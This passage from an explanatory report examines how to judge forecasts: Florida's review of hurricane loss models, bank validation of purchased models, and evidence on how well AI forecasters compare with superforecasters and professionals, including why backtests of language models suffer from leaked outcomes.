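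To prevent leaks, reviewers must delete their digital notes before leaving, and the company checks their workbooks and removes any page containing a secret. At the closed meeting, attendees must give up their phones and hand over any notes at the end. The companies have accepted these terms for two decades, which weakens the claim that outsiders can never inspect a commercial model.

#### What the experts test

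The commission sorts its standards into six groups.

| Group | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| General | Staff qualifications, documents, use of AI |
| Meteorological | How often hurricanes strike, their strength and winds |
| Statistical | Fit to past data, sensitivity to inputs, known losses |
| Vulnerability | Damage to buildings and their contents |
| Actuarial | Insured losses, deductibles and policy limits |
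| Computer | Code, testing, security and control of changes |

Some of the statistical tests require the model to reproduce the losses of past hurricanes without consistently overestimating or underestimating them. The comparison must use claims from more than two insurers and include Irma, Michael and Ian, as well as Helene and Milton where data are available. These backtests can reveal large errors on known storms, but a good match is weaker evidence because the companies can use the same history to build the model.

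Another test checks whether the company simulated enough hurricanes. With too few, chance could distort the average loss, so the standard error must be below 2.5% of the estimated loss in each county. A model with the wrong hurricane rate could still pass easily, because the test checks only the number of simulations.

The most revealing tests use invented events. New companies, and those that have significantly changed their wind models, must simulate hurricanes moving due west across southern Florida. The simulation places the same single-storey masonry house, insured for $100,000, at each of 682 points on land. For each of three hurricane strengths, the company runs 100 combinations of inputs such as central pressure, forward speed and the distance from the centre to the strongest winds.

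Varying all the inputs together shows which ones matter most. In the expert team's demonstration, the distance to the strongest winds accounted for about 89% of the uncertainty in losses from a category 5 hurricane, but only 17% for category 1. Reviewers of a model that behaved like this would know to examine that distance closely for the strongest storms. Before visiting a company, the team also repeats the analysis from the company's results, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's account.

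Other tests change the house instead of the storm. Companies calculate losses for a weak version of a house, built in 1980 with a less secure roof and unprotected windows, and for a strong version built in 2007. A model that predicted more damage to the stronger house would have an obvious fault, which could be found without waiting for a hurricane.

Olszewski and Sandroni's work implies that tests on invented storms can also reveal differences between two models that agree on every hurricane that has struck Florida. These tests don't show which model is right.

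In 2025 the commission added standards for artificial intelligence. Companies now have to document where they use AI in developing and running the model, how they trained it and how they measured its effectiveness. Reviewers will also examine how programmers use AI to write the model's software. Even with these standards, a neural network inside the model would still be opaque.

#### A public model for comparison

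Florida also paid for its own model, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, built by a team led by Florida International University. The commission first accepted it under its 2006 standards and most recently under its 2023 standards. The state's insurance regulator can run an insurer's properties through it and compare the result with the private model's.

Suppose the private model gives an average yearly loss of $1,500 for a group of houses and the public one gives $900. The regulator still doesn't know the true figure, but can ask where the $600 difference comes from. The models might differ on the frequency of storms, the wind over land or the strength of the roofs, and engineers can investigate each separately.

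Agreement between the two models would be less informative than disagreement. Both are based on much the same historical hurricanes and scientific papers, so they can share a mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent records would be.

#### What the commission means by accurate

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology finds that an accepted model will produce "accurate and reliable" estimates, given current data and science. The law doesn't define these words. The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets the standards, and a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results when used repeatedly, without known bias. It adds that accuracy cannot necessarily mean matching known facts exactly. These definitions are more modest than a homeowner's reading might be, which is that the estimates have turned out to be right.

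Acceptance therefore means that experts have looked inside the model and found that it follows current science, runs as described and behaves sensibly, but not that anyone has measured how well it forecasts losses. The visiting experts are supposed only to verify information and make observations, not to give an opinion on whether a model is appropriate. If the standards contain a mistake, every accepted model could contain it too.

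Unlike many track records, the review shows whether the model in use is the one that produced the good results, because acceptance applies to a particular version. A company that submits a new version must list its changes, give a reason for each and show how much each component altered the average statewide loss.

The commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year, and its acceptance of a model expires. This process needs qualified people, but in November 2025 all five commission seats appointed by the state's Chief Financial Officer were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer systems. The remaining seven members were just enough for a quorum, so one absence would have prevented a vote. The visiting team still had eleven experts, but they only report on a model, and the commission decides whether to accept it.

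### What supervisors ask of banks

Banks buy many models they can't fully inspect, for example to estimate credit losses. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that made a bank responsible for validating its own use of a purchased model, even if the vendor kept the code secret. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank has to confirm which version applies before relying on the details.

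The 2011 text told banks to get evidence from the vendor about how it had developed and tested the model, and about the model's assumptions and limitations. Banks then had to compare the forecasts with their own results and keep doing so after the purchase. A bank that couldn't see the code had to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output responded, and on comparisons with other models. Banks also had to justify any adjustments they made and have a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model.

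The manager could ask for much of this before renewing the firm's contract. She could invent twenty situations, such as a naval build-up with and without peace talks, and watch the firm run its model on all of them. If the forecast chance of closure was higher with talks than without, she would want an explanation before paying for another forecast.

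## How well do language models forecast events that have not happened yet?

The third forecast on the shipping manager's desk, the 60% with two pages of reasons, came from a language model. A firm that files one forecast a week needs years to build a useful record, but a language model can answer hundreds of questions in a day. Since 2024, two organisations have used this speed to compare AI systems with skilled people on questions whose outcomes are not yet known. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is one of the researchers, runs ForecastBench, and the forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between bots and professional forecasters. In 2026 the best AI systems roughly caught up with the people in both.

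### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, divides them into two equal groups. A program generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with public data on conflicts, economies, share prices and Wikipedia records. Examples from September 2025 are whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later, and whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual. Market questions come from sites where people already bet or forecast, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Examples are whether India and Pakistan would suffer at least 100 military casualties in fighting by the end of September, and whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

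Entrants give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different date between a week and ten years ahead. A new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, when enough of its questions have resolved to give a fairly stable score.

ForecastBench's human forecasts are the medians from a single round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions, 90 of them market questions. Karger and colleagues found that these medians were more accurate than the forecasts of the best language model of the time. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

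Today's systems have answered none of those questions, so their raw Brier scores can't be compared directly with the superforecasters'. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the market's own score:

adjusted score = (*p* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)²,

where *m* is the market price on the day the forecast is due. If the price is 60%, a forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market.

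Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every forecaster together. The superforecasters answered some of the same questions as the models of 2024, those models shared questions with slightly later ones, and so on up to the present. Chess ratings link players from different generations in much the same way. Each link can add some error, so the comparison with the superforecasters gets less reliable as the chain grows.

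### The July 2026 result

In October 2025 the best language model on the leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected the best models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028.

It took slightly less time than that. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from a company called Cassi AI. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe how an earlier version of its scaffold worked:

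1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves recent articles and removes any that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models use the remaining articles to make separate forecasts.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and settles on one probability.
5. If the question came from a prediction site, the system compares that probability with the market price. When the two are far apart, a model reviews the forecast and can change it.

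The last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters at the time. The institute says the overall design has stayed similar since then, but the system has become better at searching and using data.

The institute calculated how often luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one it observed between each system and the superforecasters if the two were equally accurate. The figure was 41% for Cassi, 16% and 15% for two entries from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. Gaps that luck would produce this often are weak evidence of a real difference, but they don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, because a small enough test can fail to detect even a large difference.

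Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries outranked them on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute thinks language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, where it helps to look up a lot of data and calculate past frequencies. It considers market questions a better test of judgment, since they often concern unusual events.

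The institute cautioned that the human forecasts were two years old, that the scores would change as more questions resolved, and that the margins of error overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

### Was the comparison fair to the superforecasters?

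*Not So Fast*, from the company Good Judgment, disputed the institute's finding within the month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it would lose business if its clients decided that software was as good.

One complaint is that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts frozen in July 2024. This may matter less on market questions, because each side's score is its margin over the market at the time. The comparison is fair if markets are about as hard to beat now as they were then. If they have become harder to beat, perhaps because good bots now trade on them, the 2024 margin overstates how well superforecasters would do today. But superforecasters could now use AI tools that didn't exist in 2024, and only a new round of human forecasts can show which effect is larger.

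Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams did better than individuals, which supports this objection. But ForecastBench scores the group's median, which cancels out some individual errors, and the AI systems couldn't revise their forecasts either. So the contest was reasonably even, but it probably underestimates what a client gets from a superforecaster team that works on a question for weeks.

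The choice of questions is a more serious problem for a customer like the shipping manager. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment points out that a sports database or climate record can settle these questions, whereas its clients ask about new risks and situations with little data. It says language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small.

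Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which decision makers propose the questions, everyone can update their forecasts, and all forecasts are public. Such a contest would address most of its objections, including the one about old human forecasts.

### Are the AI systems copying the market?

ForecastBench's main leaderboard shows entrants the market price for each market question, usually as it stood ten days before the forecast is due, so an entrant can get a good score by repeating that price. According to Bastani and colleagues, GPT-4.5 repeated the prices it saw almost exactly, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and typically differed from the price by half a percentage point.

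Simple systems score much higher when they are shown the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compares models that the institute ran twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. They scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on the index where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so on average the models' own reasoning made the forecasts worse.

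These models had no access to news, unlike scaffolds such as Cassi's. Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts on market questions that had since resolved. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

ForecastBench's adjusted score, which Dominus used for the test, compares forecasts with the price on the due date. The post describes this, not quite correctly, as the price that entrants "were handed". The price in the prompt is about ten days older and less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077. Bastani and colleagues' description of the benchmark confirms that entrants see the older price. The 442 entries therefore scored worse than a more recent price than the one in their prompts, although a system with web access could have looked it up.

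In a rougher comparison, Dominus also finds that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than someone who copied the older price. The other 69 scored higher, but Dominus doesn't test how many were lucky. Many entries are older models with simple prompts, so the large number of failures is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

The two entries that came closest to clearly beating the due-date price were Cassi's system from May 2026 and the superforecasters.

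| | Margin over the due-date price | 95% interval | p-value, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 version | 0.022 | 0.006 to 0.040 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.035 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi don't need the correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, because the institute chose them as its human benchmark before anyone knew their scores. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was already at the top of the leaderboard, presumably on many of the questions used in the analysis. Cassi probably adds some information beyond the market price, but its true margin is likely smaller than 0.022.

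The superforecasters also saw the market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So the comparison between them and the AI systems is fair in this respect, but neither side's score measures how well it would forecast without a market.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a paper from the company Vaticinus, reports that language models added almost no information to the market price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that newer models did no better. Superforecasters added far more in the one round that included them, but that round has only 57 resolved market questions. The general result about frontier models also may not apply to a specialised scaffold.

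A forecaster can come close to the market price without copying it, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where a sensible independent forecaster would often give nearly the same number. So one anonymous entry may not have copied market prices, even though 67% of its forecasts were within half a point of them. Cassi's designers, however, disclosed that it includes a step that checks the market price.

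Comparing leaderboard scores from different months can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August they were behind Cassi, 75.6 to 76.6. The superforecasters' margin over the market hadn't changed. Their score fell 4.7 points only because the index adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to each adjusted score, and that average had risen by 37%.

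The same arithmetic shows that the AI systems really had improved. The due-date price would have scored 76.3 in April, slightly more than the best AI system, and 72.3 in August, over four points less than Cassi.

### Interest rates and the market

It is hard to predict the US Federal Reserve's decisions better than the market does, because so much money depends on predicting them correctly. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the Fed's rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market. For one meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the newspaper concluded that it lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

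Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market was a little over 90%, and the AI system fell below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates, but if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was only 0.0064 better. If the Fed had not cut rates, they would have scored 1 and the market about 0.85, a difference large enough to cancel 24 such gains. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the test covers only about a dozen decisions, far too few to show whether such confidence improves their scores.

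It was also a backtest, though the newspaper took precautions against leakage. More importantly, a system anchored to market trackers will repeat the market's mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders shifted towards betting that the Fed would stop raising rates. Good Judgment says superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is a single episode, and the company chose it knowing how it ended, but it shows what a customer would want from a forecaster who costs more than looking up a price, which is to be right when the market is wrong.

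### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids several of ForecastBench's problems. It recruits professional forecasters for each contest, so the human forecasts are recent, and it hides those forecasts from the bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 contest, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions. Ten professionals answered 99 of those questions, which included how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public.

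Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered, so a bot couldn't make the team through luck on the questions both groups answered. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

The teams' head-to-head score uses logarithms. On a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

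where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the professionals gave that outcome 70%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means that they gave it about 69%. The table shows the average for each contest. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value for the latest one, from which the interval below follows.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
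|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots showed no clear progress until mid-2025, then nearly closed the gap with professionals within a year. A July 2026 article by Good Judgment cited Metaculus as saying that professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", but the 2026 results came out later.

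The summer gap was only 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. But the interval is wider than in the spring, so either the professionals or the bots could be about six points better. A six-point difference is like giving an outcome a 66% chance instead of 70%.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. Metaculus warns that luck can easily change individual rankings, and professionals who reason alike will tend to do well or badly together. Even so, so many of them probably would not have finished ahead in both contests if the best bot were just as good.

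The bot team probably did better than its members because different bots make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when Metaculus combines their forecasts. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots made the team's score worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

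The type of question may also matter. In the spring, the bot team was behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but ahead on those that asked for a number. Only 21 questions were of the main numerical type, so this difference could easily be luck. The professionals did better on 64% of all the shared questions, but the averages were close because the bots often won by larger margins.

These results come from the best specialised bots, not from language models in general. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which give well-known models a news search and one standard prompt. At least one of them had reached the top ten in every earlier bot tournament, but none did in spring 2026, and only one was in the top 20. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. If the manager's 60% came from an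 ordinary chatbot, the specialised bots' record isn't evidence for it.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup gets more publicity because people and bots compete on one leaderboard. An AI system from Mantic finished eighth of 549 in the summer of 2025, the first bot to reach the top ten. In the press article that the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours reposted as *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), Wilson warned against reading too much into this result. The Cup had only 60 questions, and most contestants were amateurs, some of whom answered just a few. Contestants also earned points for covering more questions, which is easy for a machine.

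An AI system from the company Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Cup, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). On 20 August, with the Summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes was first, Cassi was fourth and Mantic was fifth. Metaculus says the Fall Cup ends on 1 January 2027.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, partly because an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. But he compares the Cups to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI systems are as good as the best humans.

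Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, which exclude conditional ones. This is a reasonable reading of the ForecastBench and Cup results, but the professionals' individual results on Metaculus suggest that the best people may still be slightly ahead of any single bot.

### What does "parity" mean?

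On ForecastBench, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered once, mostly on their own, in July 2024. The questions all have yes-or-no answers, and on half of them both groups could see a recent market price. On Metaculus, a team of ten selected bots is about as accurate as a team of ten current professional forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, but they could have found market prices elsewhere for some questions.

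Even if Cassi is "about as accurate" as the superforecasters, the difference between them could still matter. Assuming the two sets of results are independent, their intervals on market questions imply that Cassi's true Brier score could be anywhere from roughly 0.03 better to 0.02 worse than the superforecasters'. A gap of 0.02 is as large as the one between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025, when the institute still said that superforecasters were ahead.

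If a prediction market already has a price for the closing of the strait, the shipping manager should start with that price, which is free and which few AI systems have beaten. The language model's 60% may be little more than a copy of it, and then she would have one piece of evidence, not two. She can check by running the model again with prediction sites blocked from its searches. If the forecast drops to 35%, the 60% probably came mostly from the market.

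## Why are tests on past events unreliable for language models?

A company selling a new AI forecaster may have no live record to show the shipping manager, so it will probably show her a backtest.

Developers have good reasons to use backtests. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that a developer who changes a bot's instructions today must wait months for live questions to show whether the change helped. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting bots, can run the new version on 1,907 past questions and get scores within hours, for about $2,000. A model can also easily go out of date before a live test ends. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) notes that the top ten of one popular ranking rarely includes a model more than two months old.

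Tests on past events, or backtests, are unreliable for language models because the models can't unlearn outcomes they were trained on. Their searches and even the test questions can also reveal outcomes. Backtests work well for simple statistical models, which an economist can fit to data up to 2015 and then test on 2016. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out that nobody backtests a human trader, because a trader can't forget the Brexit vote.

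### Models remember what happened

Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, so a tester might ask only about later events. Paleka and colleagues warn that the data may extend past that date. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers' prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered that the two had met on November 15. The answer could have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October.

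A model's release date is a safer limit, but it leaves only a few months of events to test on. Some researchers instead use older events and tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 had resolved before all the models' cutoffs and 276 after. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap between their scores on the older and newer questions. On politics and geopolitics, which include the manager's question, it closed only 33%.

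The newer questions might just have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that quarter, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204. On questions about events after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from answers in its training data.

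Reading a model's explanations doesn't reveal this kind of leakage. About 99% of the explanations from models trained to reason at length appeared to use no forbidden facts, yet the gap between these models' scores on old and new questions was larger than for other models.

### The fake date tests

Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia devised tests that change only the dates in a question to check whether a model is answering from memory. Their first test has four steps.

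1. The tester gives the model three figures for the US economy in May 2005: an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. The prompt gives the date as May 15, 2005, forbids any other knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the interest rate a year later.
2. She runs the prompt 100 times and records the forecasts.
3. She changes the dates so that the same figures seem to come from early 2030, keeps the ban on knowledge from after May 2002, and runs the prompt another 100 times.
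4. She checks whether the two sets of forecasts differ by more than luck would explain.

A model that really ignored everything after May 2002 would know nothing about 2005 or 2030, so it should make the same forecasts for both. If the forecasts differ, the real date has probably led the model to use what it knows about events after May 2002.

Eliseev and Seleznev ran the test on three leading open-weight models of 2025, using 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 and forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. None of the models passed. Forecasts made with the real and fake dates differed especially around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When given the real date of November 2008, the models mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession, but their forecasts put more emphasis on inflation when the date was fake. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave such sensible reasons for expecting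 a recession that a reader would hardly suspect it of using later knowledge.

In the second test, the model may use everything known up to the forecast date. The forecasts can then legitimately differ, for example because information available in May 2021 showed that the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Such background information is still a problem for a backtest, because the model will have less of it about events after its training. All three models failed this test too. One response, supposedly written in August 2008, cited the collapse in oil prices at the end of that year.

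Failing Eliseev and Seleznev's tests doesn't prove leakage, because a model might react to the date itself. They checked for this by comparing different future dates with each other, and the differences were usually much smaller. The tests also don't measure how much memory improves a model's score.

Remembering past events may sometimes improve a model's test results only slightly. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US growth had been above 2% in that quarter. Six of seven modern models did better than a comparison model that couldn't have known the answers. But when the researchers used the modern models to read central-bank documents for a growth forecast, the estimated effect of memory on the size of the errors was only a few percent. Their test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more,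 so they couldn't tell whether memory had helped at all. Memory probably helps more when a question is directly about a famous event.

### Search results from the future

Most AI forecasters search the web, and developers have often relied on a search engine's date filter to keep later pages out of tests on past events. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They collected about 100 Google results for each question, all supposedly from before it opened, and used a language model to grade every page for information from after that date.

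For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41% at least one page directly revealed the answer. The figures for another search engine, DuckDuckGo, were 81% and 55%. The leaks took several forms:

- A missile-tracking page from 2017 included launches up to 2023, which gave away the answer to a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests.
- A 2016 article contained nothing new, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a North Korean launch in December 2023.
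- A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave an OpenAI model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.108 with pages containing major leaks and 0.242 with clean pages, which is hardly better than forecasting 50% every time. The difference between these scores is more than six times the gap between the scores of GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

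The effect on a typical backtest would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer and gave the model only the leaky pages. The same model graded the pages, though it agreed fairly well with human graders on a sample of 134.

Unedited pages can also leak information about later events, because a search engine may use later knowledge to rank them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after December 2018, the results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. They can't prove that later events caused this ranking, but if they did, checking each page for later facts wouldn't reveal the leak.

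### Questions that give away the answer

Suppose a developer in 2025 backtests a system on a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026. If the system has information that the test is taking place in 2025 and uses only resolved questions, it can deduce that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026.

Paleka and colleagues found this problem in earlier tests. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues used questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues. If a forecaster who would otherwise score 0.20 gets a tenth of the questions exactly right because of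 this flaw, the score improves to 0.18.

Questions written afterwards from news reports can also give away their answers, because news is mostly about things that happened. Dai and colleagues used a language model to write such questions. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster can guess from the question that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

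Paleka and colleagues also measured how much a question's wording reveals about its answer. They trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, while always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. On ordinary Metaculus questions, the same method got only 55% right. The researchers don't claim to have proved that leading forecasters used such clues, or that those forecasters' scores would fall without them.

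### What the remedies leave open

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. This would exclude a question about whether the Queen would reach her hundredth birthday, but allow one about whether she would be alive at the end of 2022. The rule leaves fewer questions, especially long-range ones, and doesn't prevent a model from remembering outcomes from its training data.

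A developer can also write questions by a fixed rule. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, a backtest set on July 1, 2026. Many of its questions come from official announcement calendars published before that date. One asks whether British growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% initially reported for the first quarter. The rule makes it harder for the outcome to influence the question, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions were written when their outcomes were already visible.

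FutureSearch archives 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question before the outcome is known, so later edits can't leak into them. The developer has to save the pages in time, and the system can search only those pages. According to Wang and colleagues, FutureSearch's tool still orders them by Google's current ranking.

FABench ranks its 20 million archived news pages using only text from before the test date. It also adds live web pages, which a language model screens for later information without seeing the question. When Wang and colleagues repeated the screening more carefully on 3,087 pages, they found 14 pages with later information that the first check had missed. That rate is low, but an AI forecaster can read dozens of pages for one question, which raises the chance that at least one of them reveals later information.

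Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, use a filter that has access to the answer. It lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Some of that drop may come from the filter removing too much. Wang and colleagues mention that the filter blocked a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome.

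*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model can search only an archive of Reddit posts from before a chosen date. The paper compares each forecast with both the outcome and the market price on that date. The price provides a baseline, which many backtests lack.

The archive covers only 20 Reddit forums, and half the forecasts were made no more than 23 days before the market closed. The choice of questions is a bigger concern. Ye and colleagues kept 216 of 3,427 markets after an automated check for strong evidence in earlier posts. The check used the known outcome and credited evidence supporting it, so it favoured questions on which Reddit posts supported the right answer. A forecaster who relies on Reddit would probably do worse on questions not selected this way.

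A model trained only on text written before 2016 can't have memorized the events of 2016. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models with yearly cutoffs, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one with a much earlier cutoff. Old texts still need careful cleaning to remove modern additions. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google".

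These models are also small. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that its largest model, with 4 billion parameters, comes close to ordinary models of similar size in language comprehension and common sense. But the leading AI forecasters use much stronger models, and a fair test of a small model doesn't show how well a stronger one would forecast.

Even a backtest without leakage can mislead if the developer keeps adjusting the system to do well on it. If a developer tries a hundred versions and advertises the best one, its score is probably due in part to luck. FutureSearch acknowledges this danger and treats live tournaments as the real test. It also reports that backtests rank systems in much the same order as live questions do, and Chai and colleagues found a strong correlation between their filtered backtest and live scores. So a careful backtest can help a developer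 choose between versions, even if the scores overstate how accurate they are.

### What to ask when shown a backtest

The shipping manager doesn't need the company's code to find the most likely problems. She should ask:

- Did every event happen after the release of the newest model in the system, and not just after its stated cutoff?
- Did the system search saved pages or the live web with a date filter? Can she see the pages behind its most confident correct forecasts?
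- Who wrote the questions, and had they seen the outcomes? Could each question have resolved either way by the test date?
- How well does the system do with its search switched off? If it still beats the market price by a wide margin, it may remember the outcomes.
- How many versions did the company try on these questions before choosing this one?
- How has this version done on live questions since then?

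She can also run a version of the fake date test herself. She could describe the weeks before a past closure of a strait, once with the real date and once with a date in the 2030s, and tell the system to use only her description. If the system gives a 90% chance of closure with the real date and a 40% chance with the fake one, its backtest score on similar events is poor evidence of how well it will forecast the next closure.

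## On which questions does a good record say little?

Suppose the AI forecaster passes these checks and has a good live record. That record supports its forecast about the strait only as far as the question resembles the ones already scored. Say 296 of its 300 resolved questions were about elections, prices and sport, with an average Brier score of 0.10 (lower is better), and the other four were about blockades, with an average of 0.50. The overall score would be about 0.105, and the shipping manager couldn't tell from it that the system had done worse on blockades than someone who always says 50%.

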